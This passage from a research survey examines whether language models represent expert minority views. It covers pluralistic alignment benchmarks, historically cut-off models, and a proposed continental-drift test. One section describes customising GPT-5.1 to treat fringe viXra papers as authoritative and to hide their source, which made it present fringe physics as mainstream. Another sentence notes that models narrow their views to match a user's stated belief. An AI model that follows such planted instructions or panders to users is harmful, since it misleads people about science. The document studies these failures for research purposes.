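The match was worst where people disagreed most. Some of that pattern is probably noise, because only three to five people labelled each comment, too few to estimate well how a wider group would divide. But the four models also differed considerably from people on comments where all the annotators agreed (0.31 to 0.56, against 0.10 for the trained model), and noise can't easily explain that.

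*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports that several studies have found that models exaggerate common perspectives and either don't encode less frequent ones or don't generate them. Measuring output can't show which of these is happening. Gong and colleagues' comparison suggests that failure to generate them is at least part of the problem, since some of the missing variety returned when they asked for it.

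### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralistic alignment is research on making models reflect a range of human views instead of a single one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model could do this.

An *Overton pluralistic* model, named after the Overton window (the range of political ideas the public considers acceptable), presents all the reasonable answers to a question. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, such as that of a culture or a school of thought. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so it meets the opinion target described above.

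The first definition depends on what counts as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. An Overton pluralistic answer could therefore include both an expert minority view, because it has some evidence, and a popular misconception, because many people believe it.

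Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as *correct* if evidence conclusively verifies it or if the overwhelming majority of people of various backgrounds would accept it. Taken literally, the second condition could make a misconception correct if it is as popular as the one about learning styles. They presumably had uncontroversial facts in mind, but anyone who builds a test from surveys alone would run into this problem.

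They recognise that a badly chosen window could produce false balance by presenting weak and strong positions as equals. One remedy they suggest is to state the support or certainty for each answer, though they note that models struggle with this. An expert minority view needs this information, because otherwise readers see the view but have no reason to prefer it to the popular one.

#### Matching a population

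Distributional pluralism is the form of pluralism that helps an expert minority least. A model that matched American public opinion would reject the learning-styles claim only about 7% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues describe this proportionality as a limitation, because a model would often repeat a harmful opinion if it were common.

Wagner and Abend use the question of whether the Earth is flat to illustrate a different problem. If 80% of people say it is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% aren't sure, a model that samples from this distribution will confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that anyone disagrees. Wagner and Abend prefer a single answer that describes the split and mentions the scientific evidence. This would also help an expert minority, if the model can report the evidence correctly.

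The result also depends on whose opinions the model has to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works and sorts the groups used for comparison into whole populations, countries or regions, and demographic subgroups. Experts aren't one of these classes, although another part of the survey discusses work on professional roles.

A model can match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two percentages. Its average is still right at 50%, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Errors about experts would be even easier to miss, because if experts make up 1% of a population, a model could be completely wrong about their views and its estimate for the whole population would change by at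 most one percentage point.

#### Adopting a view on request

Steerable pluralism seems more promising because a user could ask for the view of researchers who study learning, even if there are few of them. The persona hypothesis gives some reason to expect this to work. But the user has to know which experts to ask for, and a model's ability to give any perspective on request doesn't show which one is best supported.

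### Measuring coverage

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a test of how many viewpoints a model's answers represent. The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and chose 60 questions about politics and values. Each participant answered three questions in their own words, rated how well eight models' answers represented their view, and voted on other participants' statements.

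The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. A model's answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5. Coverage is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over questions.

The models' coverage scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Taking the best of all eight models' answers for each viewpoint would have raised the score only to 0.687, so some viewpoints were missing from every model's answer. The missing viewpoints were not always minority ones. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, seven of the eight models did worse than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes a high average rating harder to achieve.

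A small group's view counts for much more in the unweighted score than in the weighted one. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covered only the most common one, held by about 61% of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5%, would score 0.33 (2/6) without weighting and 0.66 with it. Leaving out the mixed position would lower the unweighted score by about 0.17 but the weighted score by only about 0.05. About 60 people rated the answers to each question, so a group of 5% is only about three people.

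OvertonBench deliberately avoids questions that depend on factual knowledge, and none of its viewpoints is right in the way that a correction of a misconception is. It therefore measures whether people feel represented, regardless of the evidence for their views. This suits its purpose, but a high score wouldn't show that a model treats an expert minority well.

#### Coverage without validity

A model could achieve perfect coverage by listing every view it can think of, including some that nobody holds. Wu and Bodhwani therefore want evidence that the views in an answer are valid as well as numerous. If $V$ is the set of views in an answer and $W$ is the set of reasonable views, one can measure the two properties as

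$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|V\cap W|}{|W|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|V\cap W|}{|V|}$$

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) used a similar pair of measures on creative tasks, such as thinking of uses for a rope and writing Harry Potter stories. It counted a human response as covered if a model produced something close in meaning. Five open models covered 35% to 47% of human responses on average, depending on the task, while an equally large sample of other people covered about 89%. The models' responses nearly always resembled something a person had written. More random sampling raised coverage but also produced more responses unlike any human one.

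The models fell furthest behind people on unusual responses, such as an odd use for a rope. Expert minority views are unusual for a different reason, and the study doesn't show whether models fall equally short on them.

Developers can train models for coverage. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, rewarded small models for matching a list of reference perspectives, for making those perspectives distinct from one another, and for following a set format:

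$$R = \alpha_{\text{cov}}\,r_{\text{cov}} + \alpha_{\text{uniq}}\,r_{\text{uniq}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

Coverage rose sharply, and a model with 3 billion parameters outperformed one with 20 billion. But the reward doesn't depend on how well supported a perspective is, so a model gets the same reward for matching a weak argument as a strong one, and no reward for indicating which is stronger.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief. A user who mentions believing in learning styles may therefore be less likely to hear the case against them.

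### Minority opinions in summaries

Governments and citizens' assemblies may use models to summarise thousands of public comments, so a view the model leaves out may never reach the people who decide. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on this task. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and had models summarise each set. A small model trained on people's ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the summary represented each opinion.

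The researchers identified minorities in two ways. First, they asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Second, they used software to find opinions whose meaning was unusual. The average gap for these was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. For opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

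The gaps are real but small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). The two methods mostly picked out different people, overlapping by less than ten per cent. Some participants who considered themselves a minority felt alone but held common views. Some of the unusual opinions were just very specific, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and a good summary might omit them.

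Neither group is an expert minority. If an economist had submitted a comment on tariffs, the summariser would have had to identify it as better reasoned as well as less common. Even a summary that perfectly represented all 1,000 people would give the economist only a thousandth of the weight.

### Matching experts instead of the public

If matching the public gives experts too little weight, developers could try to match experts directly. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on qualities such as originality and market size. Without any information about the experts, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same score as the expert 17.9% of the time. Editing a small part of the model's parameters to imitate each expert raised this to 27.9%.

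The researchers then added each expert's description of how they assign scores. Accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. Adding the experts' explanations of example scores also lowered accuracy for seven. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their descriptions after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. A third possibility is that a small model uses long descriptions poorly.

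The nine experts judged matters such as market potential, on which they often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier scores. Matching their judgements is harder than reporting a settled scientific answer. The result is more relevant to disputes within science than to settled questions, because in a dispute an expert's judgement may also depend on experience that is never published.

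#### Economists as the standard

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with leading academic economists who had given 45,983 responses to 885 propositions about economics. Given five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", the models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time, and did so less often where the economists were more divided. The models chose "strongly agree" in only 0.1% of their answers, compared with 13.1% for the economists, yet they reported higher average confidence (7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8).

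Despite this, 13 of the 15 models were better calibrated than the economists by a standard measure. To calculate it, one sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers fall in bin $b$. The error was 0.061 for GPT-5.2 and 0.218 for the economists.

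But "accuracy" here means agreement with the economists' most common answer, so an economist who dissents is wrong by definition, and one who dissents confidently looks badly calibrated. The most confident economists agreed with the majority less often than moderately confident ones did, and Gürdal and Torul suggest that this is because the most confident economists were those with minority views. If some of them turn out to be right, the measure will have recorded their knowledge as overconfidence. The study's target is therefore a fourth kind, the majority opinion of experts, and a model could match it perfectly without giving any weight to an expert minority.

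#### Experts and the public on the same questions

Few studies compare a model's answers with those of both ordinary people and experts. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) used questions about contracts from earlier studies of ordinary people and of legal professionals from elite law schools. Most models' answers were closer to those of ordinary people. Like them, the models answered that hidden fees were unfair but that the contract was still enforceable. However, the researchers had asked the models to answer as people, which may have encouraged lay answers. The questions also concerned judgements of fairness and consent more than facts.

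*Generics in science communication* (2026) comes closer to the design needed to study minority views. It asked lay people, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek to rate how credible and how general the same scientific conclusions were.

Researchers could extend this design to claims whose truth is settled. They could ask a model how likely each claim is to be true, how many people accept it, and also what share of a named expert group accepts it. The claim about learning styles would be a useful test because it was also popular with people who had taken many neuroscience courses. A model that had only learned that experts reject myths would badly underestimate how many of that group accept it. If the model represented the three quantities separately, it could give the claim a low probability of being true while giving high estimates of its acceptance both in that group and among people generally.

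## Scientific views disputed when the training text was written

In 1930, there were serious arguments both for and against the claim that the continents had moved, and the dispute was still unsettled. Researchers can use a dispute like this to test a language model only after it has been settled, and only if the model's training text doesn't include the outcome.

### Why modern models are poor judges of old disputes

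A modern model's training text includes how old scientific disputes were settled, and the model mostly judges old beliefs as people do today, even while playing someone who held them. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that telling the model to forget what happened later doesn't reliably work either.

Hiding the names may not help. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a small experiment with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model. The model read about five scientific episodes, three historical and two invented, and chose between two rival explanations for each. One episode was the dispute over quasicrystals, which the chemist Linus Pauling wrongly insisted were ordinary crystals grown together. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would score 50%.

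| Episode | Real names | Names replaced | Names replaced, statistics removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two invented episodes | 83 | 25 | 38 |

The paper concludes that the model was recalling these episodes rather than judging them. The model could still identify relativity after the renaming because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. But the model also did much worse on the invented episodes, which have no outcome to recall, so part of the drop probably comes from the renaming itself. The model was also asked which explanation reinterpreted the existing theory, not directly which one was true.

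### Models trained only on old text

The alternative is to train a model on text written before the dispute ended. Researchers have built several such models, and three are large enough to be of interest here. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which draws nearly 98% of its training text from books in Harvard's library and only 0.13% from a collection of Royal Society papers. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, which was trained on books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The third model, GPT-1900, was further trained on old physics texts.

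Luo and colleagues tested all three models for leaks (knowledge from after the cutoff) by asking the chat versions about 1,744 historical events from 1700 to 2025. In the last two rows of the table, the lower figure counts answers that gave the right year and other correct details. The higher figure counts all answers that gave those details, with or without the right year.

| | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM | Talkie |
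|---|---|---|---|
| Text ends in | 1900 | 1913 | 1930 |
| Parameters | 3.3 billion | 7.2 billion | 13 billion |
| Tokens of text | 22 billion | 54 billion | 260 billion |
| Recalled events before the cutoff | 5.6–13.5% | 6.2–20.3% | 34.5–53.3% |
| Recalled events after the cutoff | 0.0–0.2% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.0–0.9% |

The models recall few events even from the period their training text was meant to cover, so their low recall of later events understates how many of those events leaked into the text. TypewriterLM recalls 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones. If it recalls leaked events as often as earlier ones, about 3% of later events are in its training text (0.6/20.3).

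Another test measures the probability a model gives to descriptions of events. Talkie and TypewriterLM give lower probability to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model does not. This shows that the cutoffs hold on average, but it can't rule out individual leaks. For example, Levine and colleagues report that Talkie learned some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900's training data also included some text from after 1900, so its developer trained a stricter version.

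Later knowledge can also enter a model after pretraining. Talkie learned to converse partly from dialogues with Anthropic's Claude. Luo and colleagues instead built TypewriterLM's example answers from words in the old source texts, though modern models still helped write the questions and select the examples.

#### What researchers have tested so far

No published experiment with these models appears to test whether they favour minority theories that were later accepted. Levine and colleagues propose checking whether such models can arrive at discoveries made after their training text was written. They repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, but don't report an attempt.

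The work on GPT-1900 comes closest to testing a model on scientific views that were disputed when its training text was written. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a model card, describes a version that was rewarded for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect. This version scored 0.58 on a physics test. But the training may have taught it modern answers, and explaining a puzzling observation is a different task from choosing between two groups of experts.

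*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (De Bernardis, 2026) examined an older dispute, over whether the Earth moves. De Bernardis trained a 110-million-parameter model on general English with the astronomy filtered out, then trained a copy further on astronomy from before Copernicus. The first model mentioned a moving Earth in 8.3% of its continuations and the second in 5.7%. About 94% of the output was only partly coherent, so these mentions weren't rediscoveries of Copernicus's theory. Some may also have come from Aristotle and Ptolemy, whose books were in the astronomy collection and discuss a moving Earth in order to reject it.

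In a second experiment, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B wrote much more often about epicycles and celestial spheres after training on the same astronomy. But among the answers that used this old vocabulary, the share that put the Earth at the centre hardly changed. A test therefore has to score what a model claims separately from how old-fashioned it sounds.

### A test with continental drift

In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and drifted apart. *Quantum Abduction* (2025) summarises his evidence: matching fossils on both sides of oceans, matching rocks in Africa and South America, and traces of glaciers in places that are now tropical. Most geologists thought continents did not move, and Wegener could not plausibly explain what could move them. The dispute lasted about half a century.

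Talkie is the best of the three models for this test. Wegener's book appeared in English in 1924, and American geologists published a largely hostile set of papers about it in 1928, so Talkie's training text should include both sides of the argument. TypewriterLM's English training text stops a year after Wegener's first German papers, so that model could serve as a baseline trained on the older geology but not on the argument.

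The first thing to check is whether later text leaked into the training data. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and other series that began before 1913 and continued long afterwards. The library catalogue sometimes gave only the date of the first volume. Geological journals often run for decades, so the same error could bring in papers from the 1960s, when geologists changed their minds. Questions about historical events would not detect these papers. A better check is whether the model assigns a higher probability to later terms such as "sea-floor spreading" than to invented terms made of equally common words.

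#### What to measure in the answers

Talkie isn't good at writing open-ended answers. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. Models trained on old text did best on it when scored by the probability they gave to the right answer, while commercial models did better when the models had to write answers themselves. The drift test should therefore compare the probabilities of prepared sentence endings.

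Let $L(q)$ be the logarithm of how many times more probable "have moved" is than "have always stayed in place" after the opening $q$. Researchers could calculate

$$m = L(\text{“In truth, the continents”}) - L(\text{“Most geologists believe that the continents”})$$

If $m$ is positive, the model rates continental drift as more likely to be true than it predicts geologists would. Wording could also produce this result, for example if dissenters write "in truth" especially often, so the researchers should average over many openings.

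A model's probability for continental drift can be a good estimate even if it is below one half. Suppose one in twenty theories that most experts reject is later accepted, and the evidence available in 1930 was five times as likely if the continents had moved as if they hadn't. The odds of drift would then be 5 to 19, a probability of about 0.21. A model that gave drift 0.21 and other rejected theories about 0.05 would have done very well.

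#### Why theories that stayed rejected are needed

A high score for continental drift alone would mean little, because researchers would have chosen it knowing that it was later accepted. A model that favored all bold theories would also pass. The test therefore needs other theories that most experts doubted in 1930, including some that were later accepted and some that were not.

Some disputed views were later accepted, such as J Harlen Bretz's claim that a gigantic flood had carved the scablands of Washington State and Peyton Rous's claim that a virus causes a cancer in chickens. Others failed, such as Percival Lowell's claim that intelligent beings had built canals on Mars and Alexander Gurwitsch's claim that living cells emit rays that make other cells divide. The researchers should match the two groups by field, by how much the training text discusses them and by how many experts supported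 them. Ideally, they would take every dispute from reviews written in the 1920s and look up the outcomes afterwards, so that hindsight doesn't affect which disputes they choose.

The result is then the difference between the two groups' averages:

$$\Delta = \bar m_{\text{accepted later}} - \bar m_{\text{still rejected}}$$

A general bias toward bold theories raises both averages, so it cancels out when they are compared. With 20 matched pairs, the model would have to rate the later-accepted theory higher in at least 15 to do better than chance at the conventional 5% significance level.

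Wegener's theory provides another control. *Quantum Abduction* notes that he was right about drift but wrong about its mechanism, which he thought involved forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides. Critics calculated that these forces were far too weak. Both claims have the same author, appear in the same books and were unpopular with the same geologists. A model that relied only on Wegener's authority would rate both claims highly, whereas one that relied on the arguments should rate drift well above the mechanism.

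A negative result would matter only if the model were capable enough for the test. To check this, researchers could put the 1960s magnetic measurements of the sea floor in the prompt, described in the language of 1930. If these didn't make the model give continental drift a higher probability, the model would be too weak for the test. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of Talkie, with the same design, on present-day web text. The twin should strongly favour drift, and if its scores didn't show this, the scoring method would be at fault.

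#### What to measure in the activations

A truth probe for Talkie has to be trained on claims that were settled by 1930 and remain so, including some popular errors that experts had already corrected. Researchers can then test the probe on errors that the experts of 1930 shared. For example, textbooks of the time commonly said that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. If the probe scores "48" as true, its score matches the expert opinion of the time, which is a reasonable result for a model with no access to better counts.

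For disputed theories, the question is whether the probe's score $s$ contains anything beyond expert opinion and repetition:

$$s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_E E_i + \beta_F F_i + \beta_V V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $E$ is the theory's expert support in 1930, $F$ is its text frequency, and $V$ is 1 if experts later accepted it and 0 if they didn't. If $\beta_V$ is clearly positive, the activations partly distinguish the theories that experts later accepted from the rest, although expert opinion in 1930 did not. If $\beta_V$ is near zero but the answers in the prompt experiments respond properly to evidence, the model may be able to weigh arguments in a prompt without having weighed those in its training text.

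A positive $\beta_V$ wouldn't prove that the model had weighed evidence. Later-accepted theories may have had more careful authors, and the model could have learned to recognise careful writing. Removing the fossil or glacier evidence from a prompt while keeping its style would help separate these explanations.

### Measuring opinion in a live dispute

Current disputes have no settled answer to score a model against, but researchers can still measure what experts think. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, did this for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. Some superconductors work at much higher temperatures than the standard theory allows, and physicists have disagreed about why since the 1980s.

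Cheng and colleagues collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 18,000. They identified nine proposed mechanisms with help from software and experts. A language model then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism, and those supported 1.79 mechanisms on average.

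The results follow the history of the field. Early papers mostly favoured the standard explanation, in which vibrations of the crystal pair up electrons. Magnetic explanations quickly gained support after the discovery of copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s, and the standard explanation regained support in the early 2000s with the discovery of superconductivity in magnesium diboride. In a check on 50 papers, rewording the instructions changed the scores little, while switching to another language model changed them most.

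This method measures expert support, and a model could apply it perfectly without representing which mechanism is right. Cheng and colleagues warn that a mechanism with few papers isn't necessarily wrong. Their method may also underestimate the size of minorities. It keeps only highly cited papers, which excludes work that most of the field ignored. Its scoring scale has no value for opposition, so a paper that refutes a mechanism apparently gets the same zero as one that never mentions it. The method also counts papers rather than scientists, so a large laboratory can count for more than a lone dissenter.

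The measurements could nevertheless help to test judgment. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024. Researchers could ask each model how probable a mechanism is, call the answer $m_t$, and see whether it helps to predict expert support $E$ some years later:

$$E_{t+10} = a + b\,E_t + c\,m_t + \varepsilon$$

If $c$ is positive, the model's view and present opinion together predict future opinion better than present opinion alone. Experts may be moving towards a mistake, though, and new materials can change opinion in ways nobody could have foreseen.

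Checking a theory's predictions against new results avoids relying on opinion. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (2026) had models propose theories and compared the theories' predictions with papers from the most recent six months. When the models aimed for novel theories, later evidence supported 61% of the testable predictions from models that could consult the literature and 34% from models that relied on memory. But only 16% of the laws proposed using the literature, and 4% of those proposed from memory, had any relevant new papers. Six months is also a short period, since geologists took about fifty years to settle the dispute over continental drift.

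### When a user doubts the consensus

Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested how users' scepticism affects three open models' answers about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. The user's message was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical, and Cheon counted phrases in the answers that asserted the expert consensus.

None of the models retreated into presenting both sides as equal on climate change, but they reacted differently:

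- **Reactive assertion:** Llama 3.1 8B asserted the consensus about three times as often to a strong sceptic as to a neutral user.
- **Surface hedging:** Qwen2.5-7B asserted it somewhat more often, but in a softer tone.
- **Non-response:** Mistral-7B's answers barely changed.

A linear probe distinguished neutral from strongly sceptical messages perfectly in Llama and Qwen, but was right only 72% of the time in Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral's answers seemed steady because the model largely failed to represent the user's doubt. But Mistral began to assert the consensus more when the user kept up the pressure for five turns, so it must have represented some of the doubt, and Cheon's conclusion may be too strong. The perfect scores in Llama and Qwen are unsurprising, because the doubt was written in the prompt and the probe could have detected its wording. Copying activations from neutral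 conversations into sceptical ones gave inconclusive results.

The reactions also varied by topic. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more firmly but vaccine myths slightly less firmly. A general tendency to defend well-supported claims should have produced the same reaction on both topics.

The users in this experiment expressed doubt without offering evidence, so a model should have kept its answer. The same is true of *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026), which used appeals to friendship and general scepticism to talk models out of facts such as the roundness of the Earth. Some newer models held out longer than older ones, though not always. Neither study included a user with a good argument, so a model that ignored all arguments would have done very well in both.

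### Fringe papers presented as mainstream

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, took ten papers on each of two physics topics from viXra, a website for alternative views that mainstream physicists mostly ignore. They uploaded the papers to customised versions of GPT-5.1, with instructions to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to cite viXra.

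Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. One question was whether an exact mathematical expression exists for the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains. Ordinary GPT-5.1's answer, that no valid expression exists, got 7 and 8. The customised version's answer, that there are several, got zero from both physicists. The customised version's answer on gravitational waves was that they are real but aren't ripples in spacetime.

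The experiment shows how easily someone can make a model present fringe science as established, since choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic and required no training. It doesn't show that the papers persuaded the model, which may have just been following instructions that ruled out the comparison that might have exposed them. Repeating the experiment without those instructions, and with a probe on an open model, would give better evidence of what the model accepts.

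Collins and colleagues argue that models normally give mainstream answers because mainstream physics dominates the internet. They add that human experts learn from one another what not to read. Models lack this experience, and viXra's authors can usually write in the style of a standard paper, so style is a poor guide. In another test, the researchers asked several models to write up a supposed detection of a neutron star with ten times the Sun's mass, several times the possible maximum. They presented the false claim as an ordinary result, and only one or two models noticed the problem. Most apparently accepted the claim without checking it against what they knew.

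### Recognising a sound dissenter

Collins and colleagues expect people who post on viXra to object that they may turn out to be right, and reply that this wouldn't change what the experiment demonstrates. Their reply is fair, but the objection matters for expert minority views. Knowing what not to read helps scientists avoid a lot of nonsense, but it also made it easy for geologists to dismiss the theory of continental drift proposed by Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist.

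Existing tests don't show whether a model that rejects crank theories would also have rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift. If most dissenting theories are wrong, a model that rejects them all will usually be right but will miss every sound one. Some tests also reward models for preferring what experts already favour. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) treats the hypothesis that experts pursued as the correct one, so a model loses marks for picking a better idea that they neglected.

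A fairer score averages the share of unsound theories that a model rejects and the share of sound ones that it takes seriously. A model that rejects or accepts every theory then scores 50%. Deferring to experts named in the prompt wouldn't raise the score much when both sides have them.

Researchers could run such a test on Talkie using the theories from the drift experiment. They could show it the case for Wegener's, Bretz's, Lowell's or Gurwitsch's theory, rewritten in one style with the authors' names removed, and measure how much each case changes the model's answer. They could then repeat the test with one crucial piece of evidence removed from each case. If the model can recognise a well-supported minority view, its answers should move further towards Wegener's and Bretz's theories than towards the other two, and removing the evidence should eliminate most of that difference.
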